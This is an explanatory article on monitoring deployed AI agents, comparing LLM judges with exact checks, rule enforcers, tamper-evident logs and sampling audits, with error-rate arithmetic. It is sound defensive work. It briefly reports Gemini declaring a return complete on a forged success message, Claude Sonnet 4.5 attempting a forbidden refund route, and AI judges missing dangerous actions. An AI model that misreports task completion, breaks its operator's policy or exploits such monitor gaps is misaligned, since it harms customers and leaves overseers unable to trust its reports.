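# Using AI models to monitor other AI models in production, and auditing without them

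## One AI model judging another in production

Organisations that deploy an AI model often have a second AI model review what the first one writes and does, and flag apparent failures. The first model might answer customers, write code or draft school exercises. The second gives a verdict on each piece of work, usually with a sentence or two of reasoning. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" because the judge is normally a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

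Companies use one model to judge another mainly because there are too many conversations for people to read. Fin, which sells a customer-service agent of the same name, reports that the agent resolves more than 2 million conversations a week. The trade news site SiliconANGLE (2026) put the number of businesses using it at more than 8,000, so the average business accounts for roughly 250 of those conversations and the largest for far more. A hypothetical agent at one very large retailer might handle 100,000 conversations a day, about a third of Fin's daily total, with a serious failure in 100 of them, such as promising a refund that it never issues or giving one customer another customer's address. If a person needs two minutes per conversation, reading one day's conversations would take about 3,300 hours, or the work of about 475 people on seven-hour days. Each of them would find a serious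 failure about once in a thousand conversations.

People who have to check everything stop checking carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, a coding agent that traditionally asks its user to approve each risky command. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the command in one approval prompt with a plainly dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an AI judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the judge, so it has an interest in the result, and the testers had none of their own work at stake, so a professional reviewer might do much better. Still, the drop over longer sessions is what one would expect of anyone who approves harmless requests all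 day.

AI systems tested before release still need monitoring afterwards. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that pre-release tests mostly happen in controlled settings and that the same input can produce different outputs at different times. At the institute's workshops in 2025, practitioners said that the difficulty of scaling human review was a barrier, and one asked how human annotation should be combined with "model as a judge". The report lists how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question.

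### What counts as an AI judge

The *monitored model* is the deployed AI model whose outputs or actions someone wants to check. An *AI judge* is a model that people have prompted or trained to give verdicts on another model's outputs. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, treat the judge as a function, which in words reads:

(result, explanation, feedback) = judge(type, criteria, item, references)

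The item is what the judge reviews, such as one conversation. The type is either pointwise, where the judge grades a single item on its own, or pairwise, where it picks the better of two. The written criteria are the judge's *rubric*. References, such as a correct answer or the retailer's refund policy, are optional. The result may be a label, a score or a ranking, and the feedback is advice on improving the item. A verdict that an output is a failure is called a *flag*.

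A *non-learned audit* is a check in which no trained model decides the verdict. It may be a fixed rule, a comparison with the company's records, a person reading a random sample, or a statistical test. An *exact check* is a non-learned audit done by software that returns the same answer for the same input, such as looking up whether a refund exists in the payments database.

Whether a check counts as AI judging depends on who or what decides the verdict. A small text classifier trained on a few thousand labelled complaints is still a learned model, even if it costs little to run and gives repeatable results, because its behaviour comes from examples and nobody can tell in advance which inputs it will get wrong. The newer judges covered in the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) are also learned models, although they gather evidence for themselves instead of scoring a fixed packet of text. Such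 a judge may query the payments database and still misread the results.

Having a person read a random sample of conversations is a non-learned check. People make mistakes too, and Anthropic's testers made a great many, but those mistakes don't come from a training process that the monitored model may share. Random sampling matters as much as human review, because analysts who read only the conversations the judge flagged never see the ones it missed. A statistical test is also affected by the judge's errors if it uses the judge's scores, but not if it uses daily refund counts.

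Working systems combine fixed rules with AI judges. In Claude Code, a fixed list lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as one that reads files, and only riskier actions reach the AI judge. Keeping track of which part is which matters because the AI judge raises a question that Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) ask in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* about any AI model that audits another: "who audits the auditor?" They propose treating auditing as a statistical problem, in which the auditor estimates, with stated uncertainty, the risk that a deployed system breaks a specified constraint.

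### The four outcomes

Every conversation either contains a real failure or does not, and the judge either flags it or does not. That makes four outcomes. Suppose the retailer's judge flags 90 of the day's 100 serious failures, and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 good conversations:

| | Real failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 999 (false positives) | 1,089 |
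| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 98,901 (true negatives) | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Four quantities follow from the table:

- *Prevalence* is the share of all outputs that are real failures: 100 / 100,000 = 0.1%.
- *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of real failures that the judge flags: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- *Specificity* is the share of good outputs that the judge leaves alone: 98,901 / 99,900 = 99%. One minus specificity is the false-positive rate, here 1%.
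- *Precision* is the share of flags that are real failures: 90 / 1,089 = 8.3%.

Sensitivity uses only the first column of the table and specificity only the second. Precision uses both columns, so it falls as failures become rarer, even when the judge stays the same. When failures are rare enough, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity can be wrong in eleven out of twelve flags.

The retailer's dashboard shows only the right-hand column of this table, with 1,089 conversations flagged and 98,911 not flagged. To split each total into real failures and good conversations, the retailer needs *ground truth*, the best available record of whether a failure occurred. This record comes from human review or from the state of the company's systems.

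Many judges return a score instead of a yes or no, so each threshold gives a different table of correct and incorrect verdicts. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the judge scores a random failure above a random good output, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, a judge with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false flags at the operator's chosen threshold when failures are rare.

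### A gate, a reviewer and a measuring instrument

Operators put AI judges to three uses, and the errors that matter differ from one to the next.

A *gate*, such as Claude Code's judge, checks an output before it takes effect and blocks what it flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the judge blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff, and let through 17% of dangerous actions in a set of 52. With so few dangerous cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. On its own, the judge's quick first pass misses only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but blocks 8.5% of the harmless ones. Anthropic therefore added a slower second pass that re-examines whatever the first has flagged, and accepted more misses to get far fewer false blocks.

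That trade makes sense because a gate has to decide so often. At 0.4% per action, a session with 100 harmless actions has about a one in three chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. Anthropic limits the disruption from each false block by telling the agent the reason, so that it can look for another way, and by having a person take over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The retailer may have no such fallback, and if it used the judge in the table as its gate, it would hold up 999 customers a day whose conversations had nothing wrong with them. A developer can accept more false blocks when work can continue after a block, and more misses when someone can undo the action.

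An *offline reviewer* reads outputs after the fact and feeds a queue for human analysts. Learning Commons, whose evaluators grade AI-written school material, offers the same judge as a gate on every output and as a scheduled check on a sample. Nobody is waiting for an offline review, so the judge can be slower and can read the whole conversation, including any later complaint from the customer. A false flag takes an analyst two minutes to read. The retailer's 1,089 flags would take about 36 hours, or a day's work for five analysts, who would find 90 serious failures. If they spent the same time reading conversations at random, they would find about one. A precision of 8.3% would be hard to defend in a gate, but it is well worth accepting in offline review.

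A lone analyst can review only 210 of the judge's flags a day. Taken in no particular order, those include about 17 of the 90 failures the judge flagged, so the retailer catches about 17% of its failures even though the judge's sensitivity is still 90%.

A judge used as a *measuring instrument* labels outputs to estimate a failure rate, and nobody acts on its individual verdicts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest uses an LLM this way to estimate what fraction of each day's views went to content that breaks a given policy. The content comes from users rather than an AI model, but the problem of counting something rare is the same. Meta reports prevalence on its platforms as a range, such as 18 to 20 in every 10,000 views, and gives only an upper limit for very rare violations.

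A judge can be wrong about many individual conversations and still be used to estimate the overall failure rate, provided that its operator knows how often it errs in each direction and those error rates hold steady. A judge that flagged exactly 100 of the retailer's conversations a day, half of them real failures and half harmless, would miss 50 failures, but its count would still give the true rate of 0.1%. The judge in the table is much better at finding failures, but anyone who counted every flag as a failure would report a rate of 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate.

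Errors in grading matter less when comparing two groups, since an error that affects both equally may not change which one ranks higher. Anthropic had a model re-grade coding sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved each command, compared with 2.4% of those where the judge did. Both figures exclude unflagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall. Users may also have chosen the approval mode to suit the task, which could explain some of the gap.

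### Agreement with people, and why it is not enough

The case for trusting AI judges began with chatbot comparisons. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues collected answers from six models to 80 two-part questions. They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 and a human chose the same winner in 85% of cases, and two humans did so in 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Because GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, it was reasonable to replace slow and costly human raters with a model when comparing chatbots. Developers have since used AI judges for much more than comparing chatbots, including as a source of reward signals in training, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge*.

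A preference vote, though, only compares two answers. In live traffic there is one answer, and the judge must decide whether it failed. A judge can rank two bad replies correctly and still pass both. Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade answers one at a time, and its agreement with people stayed at 85%, but they converted the grades into comparisons before measuring agreement, so they were still testing its ranking. A judge's grades and preferences can also conflict. Li and colleagues note that a model may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it sees them side by side.

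The rarity of bad conversations is a bigger problem. A judge that never flags anything agrees with a careful human on 99.9% of the retailer's conversations but catches none of the bad ones, so its recall is zero. A judge that agreed with people 85% of the time, with its disagreements spread evenly across good and bad conversations, would wrongly flag about 15,000 good conversations a day. Agreement over all traffic is almost entirely agreement about good conversations, yet Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) observe in *Catching One in Five* that studies of judges nearly always report it instead of recall.

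The 2023 figure is also an average over easy and hard cases. Agreement ranged from 70% when the two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far stronger. Serious failures in a polished customer-service agent are probably closer to the hard cases, since a reply with one false sentence can look just like a good reply. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their paper, which measured helpfulness, "largely neglects safety". Later results suggest checking each criterion separately. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) compared human verdicts with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on each metric for telecom and retail calls. They recommend automated scoring for some metrics and human evaluators for those that depend on context and interpretation.

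Some failures don't show up in the transcript. The text of two chatbot answers is usually enough to choose between them, but when the retailer's agent writes that it has issued a refund, a judge that sees only the transcript cannot tell whether the money moved.

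## Checking with fixed rules, system records and logs

Suppose a customer of the retailer wants to return a $45 kettle. The agent calls the refund tool and writes back, "I've refunded $45.00 to your card. Our policy gives a full refund on 'any unused item returned within 30 days'." An AI judge evaluating this answer has to decide several things at once, and most of them have exact answers. For example, ordinary software can check the payments database to see whether the money moved.

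| Question | Where the answer lies | What can decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the refund exist? | Refund records for the order | Software |
| Does the amount match? | The order, the refund record and the message | Software |
| Was the agent allowed to make this tool call? | The list of permitted tools and limits | Software |
| Does the quoted text appear in the policy? | The policy in force that day | Software |
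| Does the policy entitle this customer to a refund? | The whole policy and the facts of the case | Software in part, otherwise a person or an AI judge |
| Was the tone right? | The conversation | A person or an AI judge |

Now suppose the sentence in the policy continues "except kitchen appliances". The refund exists, the amount matches, the agent had permission and the quotation is genuine, but the agent should not have given the refund. The exact checks still help, because they leave the analyst or AI judge only one narrow question to answer. How much is left to interpret also depends on the company's data. If the retailer labels every product with a category, software can apply the exception too.

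*Willful Disobedience* (2026), a paper on finding failures in records of agents' actions, recommends explicitly separating the checks that software can do from those that need a model. Software would check whether a message is valid JSON (a common format for structured data), and a model would decide whether two differently worded replies both mean yes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses both kinds of check to grade a hypothetical refund conversation. Software checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and completed it, while an AI judge rates empathy and clarity.

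### Formats, permissions and quotations

The simplest exact check is *format validation*. A tool call normally arrives as structured text, which software parses and compares with a *schema*, a list of the required fields and the type and range of values each may take. A refund, for example, might need an order number, a positive amount and a destination. Software can also compare fields with each other. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which describes an oversight system for businesses, gives the example of an invoice whose lines must add up to its total and whose date must come before its due date. These checks need no outside information, so running them on everything takes little computation, but they can miss a correctly formatted refund that goes to the wrong customer.

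An *allowed-action list* names the tools an agent may use and the limits on each. When the agent proposes a call, software looks up the tool, compares the arguments with the limits, and refuses anything the list doesn't cover. The kettle refund would pass a $100 limit. In the test environment in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), before a call touches the database, software similarly checks that the participant proposing it owns the tool and that the arguments are admissible.

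A fixed-rule check makes mistakes when the data it compares outputs with is incomplete or out of date. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) evaluates a checker that examines an agent's shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) before they run. The checker tests whether the command parses, whether the program exists and whether the program accepts the options. Althoubi used 9,930 commands, four-fifths of them deliberately broken. The checks on syntax and program existence raised no false alarms, since they rely on the shell's own parser and program lookup. They caught half of the broken commands, because Althoubi had broken half of them in those two ways. The options check relies on a list taken from each program's help text. Adding it raised the share of broken commands caught to 95.8%, but the checker then rejected 10% of valid commands. All 198 false alarms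 involved genuine options missing from the list. A retailer that checks quoted prices against last week's catalogue will similarly reject correct prices that have changed since then.

For *quotation matching*, software extracts the words between the quotation marks and searches for them in the version of the document that was in force at the time. Matching character by character is too strict, since a curly apostrophe can make the match fail. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also accepts a match that differs only in case, symbols or formatting, and allows an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. Legal writing needs further rules. A lawyer writes "[W]here" to show that the letter's case was changed, and a simple search would flag the quotation as fabricated. The instructions in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark on detecting false legal citations,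 therefore leave that word out of the search.

Software can also check whether a cited source exists. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief with citations that ChatGPT had made up. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) notes that database lookups can largely catch this failure. A text search would also catch an error the paper reproduces from a court filing, which cites a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but quotes words that don't appear in the opinion.

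Neither check shows whether a genuine quotation supports the claim beside it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, fourteen models answered 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines and had to attach a quotation to each claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied a verbatim quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but an AI judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. Most of the rest were partly supported, and a further search of the same guideline sections raised the fully supported share to 85.1%. The model had mostly quoted too little rather than invented medical claims. The kettle agent also quoted too little, but with a worse result.

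AI judges also often miss this kind of error. Verma changed only the page number in real legal citations, so the cited page usually no longer supported the statement. Fourteen model configurations caught 37% to 61% of these errors in court opinions, compared with at least 93% when the whole case was wrong. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer ones may do better.

### Comparing the claim with the record

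Checking the agent's claim that it refunded $45 takes four steps:

1. Get the claim in a usable form. A search for dollar amounts will miss "your forty-five dollars", so it is better to have the agent fill in the order number, amount and destination as separate fields. Software can then write the sentence about the refund from those fields, so that the two cannot disagree.
2. Query the payments database directly, instead of reading what the agent or its tool reported.
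3. Require exactly one matching refund. If there are none, the agent claimed a refund that it never made. If there are two, the retailer paid twice.
4. Compare the amount, destination and status in the record with the claim.

*AI Evals*, a guide for practitioners, recommends the same approach for testing an assistant that manages contacts. The tester asks the assistant to add someone, then queries the database to check that there is exactly one matching record.

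Step 2 matters because a tool's reply can be wrong. In one test in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop and received a forged success message. It declared the task finished without checking the order's status. A monitor that read only the transcript would have seen the same forged message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls it "false success" when an agent reports completion but the state of the system contradicts the report.

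*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of checking agents' work in desktop programs such as spreadsheets and browsers. People judged 120 of the agents' attempts at tasks. Code that read each program's internal state agreed with the human verdict on 113, while an AI judge that looked at screenshots and the record of actions agreed on 95. The judge missed errors that are tiny on screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. The comparison favours code, because the study left out 17 tasks that code could not fully check. Code has difficulty checking, for example, whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. The result applies to questions with exact answers, and to a judge that could not query the program's state.

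Live traffic is also harder to check than a benchmark, which can compare the final database with a known correct one. Nobody has written down the correct outcome of each of the retailer's 100,000 conversations. The retailer can check that a refund matches what the agent told the customer and breaks no rule, but these checks can't establish whether the refund was the right outcome for that customer.

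### Rules over sequences of actions

Some failures contain no single bad action. The food-ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied in *Catching One in Five* is supposed to wait for a clear confirmation before it places an order. An order placed too early looks like any other order, and only a comparison with earlier turns shows the fault. Software can make that comparison if it has a *trace*, a list of everything the agent and customer did, in order. The rule might read:

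> Allow *place order* for cart C at step t only if the customer confirmed cart C at an earlier step s and nothing changed the cart between s and t.

The last clause is there because a customer who confirms two coffees has not agreed to a third that the agent adds afterwards. To apply the rule, software keeps one marker for each cart. It sets the marker when the customer confirms, clears it whenever the cart changes, and blocks any order if the marker is not set.

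The weak point is how the software recognises a confirmation. The rule is exact when the customer confirms by pressing a button. But if the customer types "fine, but is the milk dairy-free?", a person or a program has to interpret the reply, and misreading it can make the rule's result wrong.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such rules and a system, Agent-C, that checks each proposed tool call before it runs. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model try again. One rule for an online shop lets the agent open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer, and only if that customer owns the order. Another requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account, and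 Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there although its instructions forbade this. Agent-C blocked the refund, and the agent passed the case to a person.

With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%. A working enforcer should reach 100% on the rules it enforces, so the change in the share of tasks completed within policy is more informative. That share rose from 71.8% to 75.2%, so enforcing the rules did not hinder the work, though about a quarter of the tasks were still unfinished or done wrongly.

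### Tamper-evident logs

These checks all rely on records, and anyone who can edit the records can make a bad refund look like a good one. A *tamper-evident log* makes such edits visible. It uses a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to create another text with the same fingerprint.

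Each record in the log carries a hash that also covers the hash of the record before it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for AI agents, the calculation is in essence:

hash of record n = H(hash of record n − 1, n, contents of record n)

Suppose record 57 shows a refund of $450 and a dishonest employee changes it to $45. The record no longer matches its hash. If the employee also replaces that hash, record 58's hash no longer matches, because it depends on the old one. A verifier that recalculates the chain from the beginning will report the first mismatch.

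An employee with full control of the log could recalculate every hash from record 57 onwards, and the new chain would look valid. Cutting off the last few records also leaves a valid, shorter chain. The defence is to regularly copy the latest hash to a place the employee cannot alter. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) consider write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits, but recommend a public blockchain when two organisations are in dispute and have not agreed in advance on a neutral party. Their full system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action. If each of the retailer's conversations involved ten actions, the added storage would be roughly half a gigabyte a day.

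If the chain is intact and matches the latest outside copy, nobody has altered the records covered by that copy since it was made. Someone with full control of the log could still rewrite newer records until the next copy is made. A match does not prove that the records were true when the system wrote them, and an attacker who has taken over the machine can add false entries from then on. A match also does not prove that the log is complete, which Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude from their guarantees. The retailer can look for gaps by comparing its log with the payment processor's own list of refunds. The chain also cannot show whether an action was right, so checking it would not reveal that the kettle refund was a mistake.

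*aiAuthZ* lets an operator erase personal data, as customers can request under privacy law, from a log that nobody may otherwise edit. The log's hashes cover a fingerprint of the sensitive content, and the content is stored encrypted in a separate column. The operator can wipe that column without breaking the hash chain.

### Replaying a decision

Logs also let investigators reconstruct a decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot steered a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live, which prompt templates and generation settings it used, which customers had access to it and who approved the release. In many companies, those facts are scattered across configuration files and email threads. The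 paper cites Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires automatic logging for high-risk systems.

For each action, Bindschaedler and colleagues record what the model proposed, which safety rules it was checked against and their versions, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed. They also record the documents the model had read, the versions of the code, and any other agent that had delegated the task. They leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it.

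Replaying an exact check requires the same inputs, including the database as it was when the check first ran. An auditor who reruns the kettle check a month later may find that the retailer has since reversed the refund. The log should therefore hold the values the check read and the version of the rule. In *GaleStorm™*, Young, Teske and Thornton propose a stricter design for medical billing and digital assets, in which versioned rules run in isolation and use fixed-precision arithmetic.

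A model may give different outputs for identical inputs. Models usually pick each word partly at random, and although operators can often turn that off, small numerical differences remain. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, in standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. On shared servers, that order can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change too. The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model. An investigator should therefore rely on the stored output to establish what the model did, because reruns show only how it tends to behave. If three of ten reruns grant the refund, that doesn't establish whether the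 original run granted it.

### What no rule covers

Exact checks most often fail by missing problems that nobody wrote a rule for. One example is a 2026 simulation of Ancestor, a rule-based citation checker. Ancestor gives each citation 100 points, deducts some for an old source, a suspicious web domain or tell-tale wording, and rejects any citation that scores below a fixed threshold. In the first run, it accepted all 100 draws from genuine sources, such as government sites and journals. In the second, its designer drew 100 times at random from a pool of 50 genuine and 50 fabricated citations, getting about 48 genuine and 52 fabricated. Ancestor rejected 19, all fabricated, so its precision was 19/19 = 1.00 and its recall was 19/52 = 0.37.

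The simulation's designer wrote the fabricated citations by hand, gave them a different spread of ages from the genuine ones, and aimed the keyword rules at conspicuous misinformation. The 37% figure therefore doesn't show how many real fabrications such rules would catch. Perfect precision on 19 rejections is also weak evidence about a system that might process thousands of citations a day.

The pattern in the errors carries over to other systems. Most of the rejected citations had obvious conspiracy wording or a suspicious domain, while invented health claims without those signs often passed. No rule covered them, so they kept most of their points and scored like genuine sources. Ancestor's rules scored how a citation looked without looking it up, and a search of a publication registry would probably have caught many of the 33 that got through. The designer could at least see why they passed,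 because the record of penalties showed that no content rule had fired on them. When an AI judge misses a failure, the cause is usually harder to trace.

An operator should therefore read a pass as meaning only that the software's specific checks succeeded. If a dashboard shows the kettle conversation as "passed", a manager may believe that the refund was correct, but the software only established that the refund existed, matched, was permitted and came with a genuine quotation.

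### Rules that age and rules that misfire

Rules go out of date when the business or its software changes. If the retailer extends its return window from 30 to 60 days and nobody updates the check, it will flag correct refunds, and analysts will soon notice. It is worse if a developer renames the refund tool, because a rule that matches the old name will never fire again, and the resulting drop in violations on the dashboard will look like an improvement. *AI Evals* recommends testing every condition in a rule with examples that should pass and examples that should fail. Rerunning those examples after each change to the system would show that the rule no longer works.

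The same guide advises running a check less often, or retiring it, once it passes consistently. That makes sense for expensive tests during development, but not for monitoring rare and serious failures. A check for duplicate refunds may find nothing for months and still be worth the few milliseconds it adds to each conversation.

Rules can also be too strict. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test because it found a loophole in a simulated airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* warns against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks, because an agent may take an unexpected but correct path. A rule that forbids one specific thing, such as ordering before confirmation, leaves more room for good solutions than a script of required steps. Differences in wording also cause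 false alarms. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, converts answers to a standard form before comparing them, and its fixed checks agreed with an AI judge 99.87% of the time on tasks with little ambiguity.

A rule that is too loose is harder to notice. In the work of Kamath and colleagues, the shop's policy allows refunds to "an existing gift card", meaning one already in the customer's account, but their formal version accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". That condition would let a refund go to a stranger's gift card unless another check stopped it.

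Finally, the code may contain bugs. According to *AI Evals*, a condition that code can test directly needs no human labels. That is reasonable for a refund lookup but risky for anything complicated. Wei and colleagues tested their own AI-written checkers on 450 simple tasks and compared the results with an AI judge's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checker was wrong on 76 of those, or about one in six of all the tasks. An automated procedure repaired 68 of the 76, and the checkers' agreement with people on the separate set of 120 attempts rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The finished code was more accurate than the AI judge, but an AI judge had helped to find the mistakes in it.

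### Verified, rejected or unresolved

Exact checks need three verdicts. *Verified* means that every required check ran and passed, *rejected* means that at least one failed, and *unresolved* means that the system lacked the information or authority to decide. Without the third verdict, undecided cases have to be counted as passes or failures. If the payments database is down for an hour, counting the affected refunds as passes makes the outage look like an hour without errors, while counting them as failures sends analysts thousands of false alarms.

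Althoubi's checker lets a command through when it cannot find a list of options for the program. Withholding judgment on one ambiguous type of option cut its false alarms from 10.0% to 7.0% of valid commands. Recall did not fall, but the test contained no errors of that type to miss. Althoubi suggests letting the two exact checks block a command, while the options check, which is less certain, would only issue a warning.

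*OpenNovelty* (2026) describes an AI system that assesses whether a research paper's ideas are new. If the system judges that earlier work refutes a paper's claim to novelty, but software can't find the supporting quotation in that work, the judgment automatically changes to "cannot refute". This protects researchers from unsupported accusations, but it puts cases with missing evidence in the same category as cases where the system compared the papers and found no overlap. A separate "unresolved" verdict would keep them apart.

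How to handle an unresolved case depends on whether someone can undo the action. A gate should hold back a payment it cannot verify, but it can let a draft reply through with a warning. Althoubi tested the cautious option on code edits. When the text had shifted by one line, edits that referred to line numbers corrupted 99.1% of files without raising an error. A tool that refused any edit it could not place with confidence made one such silent mistake in 8,320 trials, though it also refused some valid edits. The agent can retry a refused edit, but a corrupted file may go unnoticed for weeks.

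In offline review, unresolved cases go into a separate queue, and a sudden rise in their number usually means that a database, document or tool has changed. In the kettle conversation, the checks verify the refund, amount, permission and quotation but leave the customer's entitlement unresolved. An analyst or an AI judge then reads the full policy clause and decides whether the exception applies.

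## Sampling for human review and testing for change

Analysts cannot read all of the retailer's conversations, but they can read a few hundred a day. If they choose these at random, they can draw conclusions about the rest. In a *simple random sample*, every conversation has the same chance of being chosen. The retailer numbers the day's conversations, software draws 300 of the numbers at random, and analysts spend about ten hours reading those conversations.

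The sample has to be random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which covers auditing model outputs with a limited number of human labels, distinguishes what the labels establish on their own from what the sampling adds. If 300 conversations are labeled clean, the other 99,700 could still all be failures. Random selection makes that practically impossible, because a random sample of 300 from a day with that many failures would almost never be entirely clean. This argument doesn't apply if an analyst just reads the first 300 conversations of the morning.

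### The rule of three

Suppose the analysts find no failures in n conversations. If the true failure rate is p, each conversation they draw is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they had not yet seen it. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that 2,995 clean cases are enough to bring it below 0.1%.

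For the retailer, whose true rate of serious failures is 0.1%, the numbers work out as follows:

| Conversations read | Analyst hours | Upper bound if all are clean | Chance of finding at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 33 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 95% |

The 26% is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰. On about three days in four, the analysts would read 300 conversations, find nothing, and be able to conclude only that the day probably had fewer than 1,000 serious failures, when it had 100. A sample of 3,000 would contain three failures on average, and finding exactly three gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.02% to 0.29%, or roughly 20 to 290 failures a day. Reading a small random sample can rule out widespread failures, but measuring the rate of rare ones takes far more reading.

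The retailer can spread the work by reading 300 conversations a day for ten days. If all 3,000 are clean, the 0.1% bound applies to the average rate over those days, but not to each day separately.

An audit must fix its sample size in advance. If 1% of conversations contain a fault, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none. A manager who draws a new sample every working day and reports the first one without faults has a 63% chance of getting one within 20 working days. *Two Conformal Constructions* warns against stopping an audit because of its results and against treating related cases as independent. Thirty conversations from each of ten customers are weaker evidence than 300 from different customers, since a fault tied to one account may recur in all of that customer's conversations.

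### Reading more where the risk is higher

*Stratified sampling* divides the conversations into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The strata might be refunds and everything else, or new and returning customers. Suppose 10,000 of the day's conversations concern refunds, and these contain 80 of the 100 serious failures. If the retailer can afford to read 3,000 conversations, it might divide them like this, with a typical result:

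| Stratum | Conversations | Read | Failures found | Conversations each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 10,000 | 2,000 | 16 | 5 |
| Everything else | 90,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 90 |

The analysts find 16 failures instead of the three they would expect from a simple random sample. But dividing 16 by 3,000 gives a rate of 0.53%, more than five times too high, because refunds make up two-thirds of the sample and a tenth of the traffic. To correct for this, the retailer multiplies each stratum's failure rate by its share of the traffic and adds the results:

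(0.1 × 16/2,000) + (0.9 × 0/1,000) = 0.08%

That is 80 failures a day. A single failure in the second stratum would have raised the estimate to 170, since each conversation read there represents 90. The rule of three also applies within a stratum, so finding no failures in 1,000 conversations bounds the rate there at 0.3%, or up to 270 failures a day. Concentrating on refunds gives the retailer more failures to learn from and a good estimate of the refund failure rate, but most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the stratum it samples lightly.

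The weights depend on knowing each conversation's chance of selection. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) describes a review of software that removes information about race from documents used in criminal charging. The reviewers planned to read 80 of 2,081 short documents (3.8%) and 20 of 2,798 long ones (0.7%), then use those rates to correct for oversampling the short ones. A collection of customer complaints has no such rates, so it can show how the agent fails but not how often. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running conversations, calculates rates only from a proportional sample. That sample contained only 40 messages that depended on something said much earlier, so the benchmark's designers added a set of 364 such messages for detailed comparisons.

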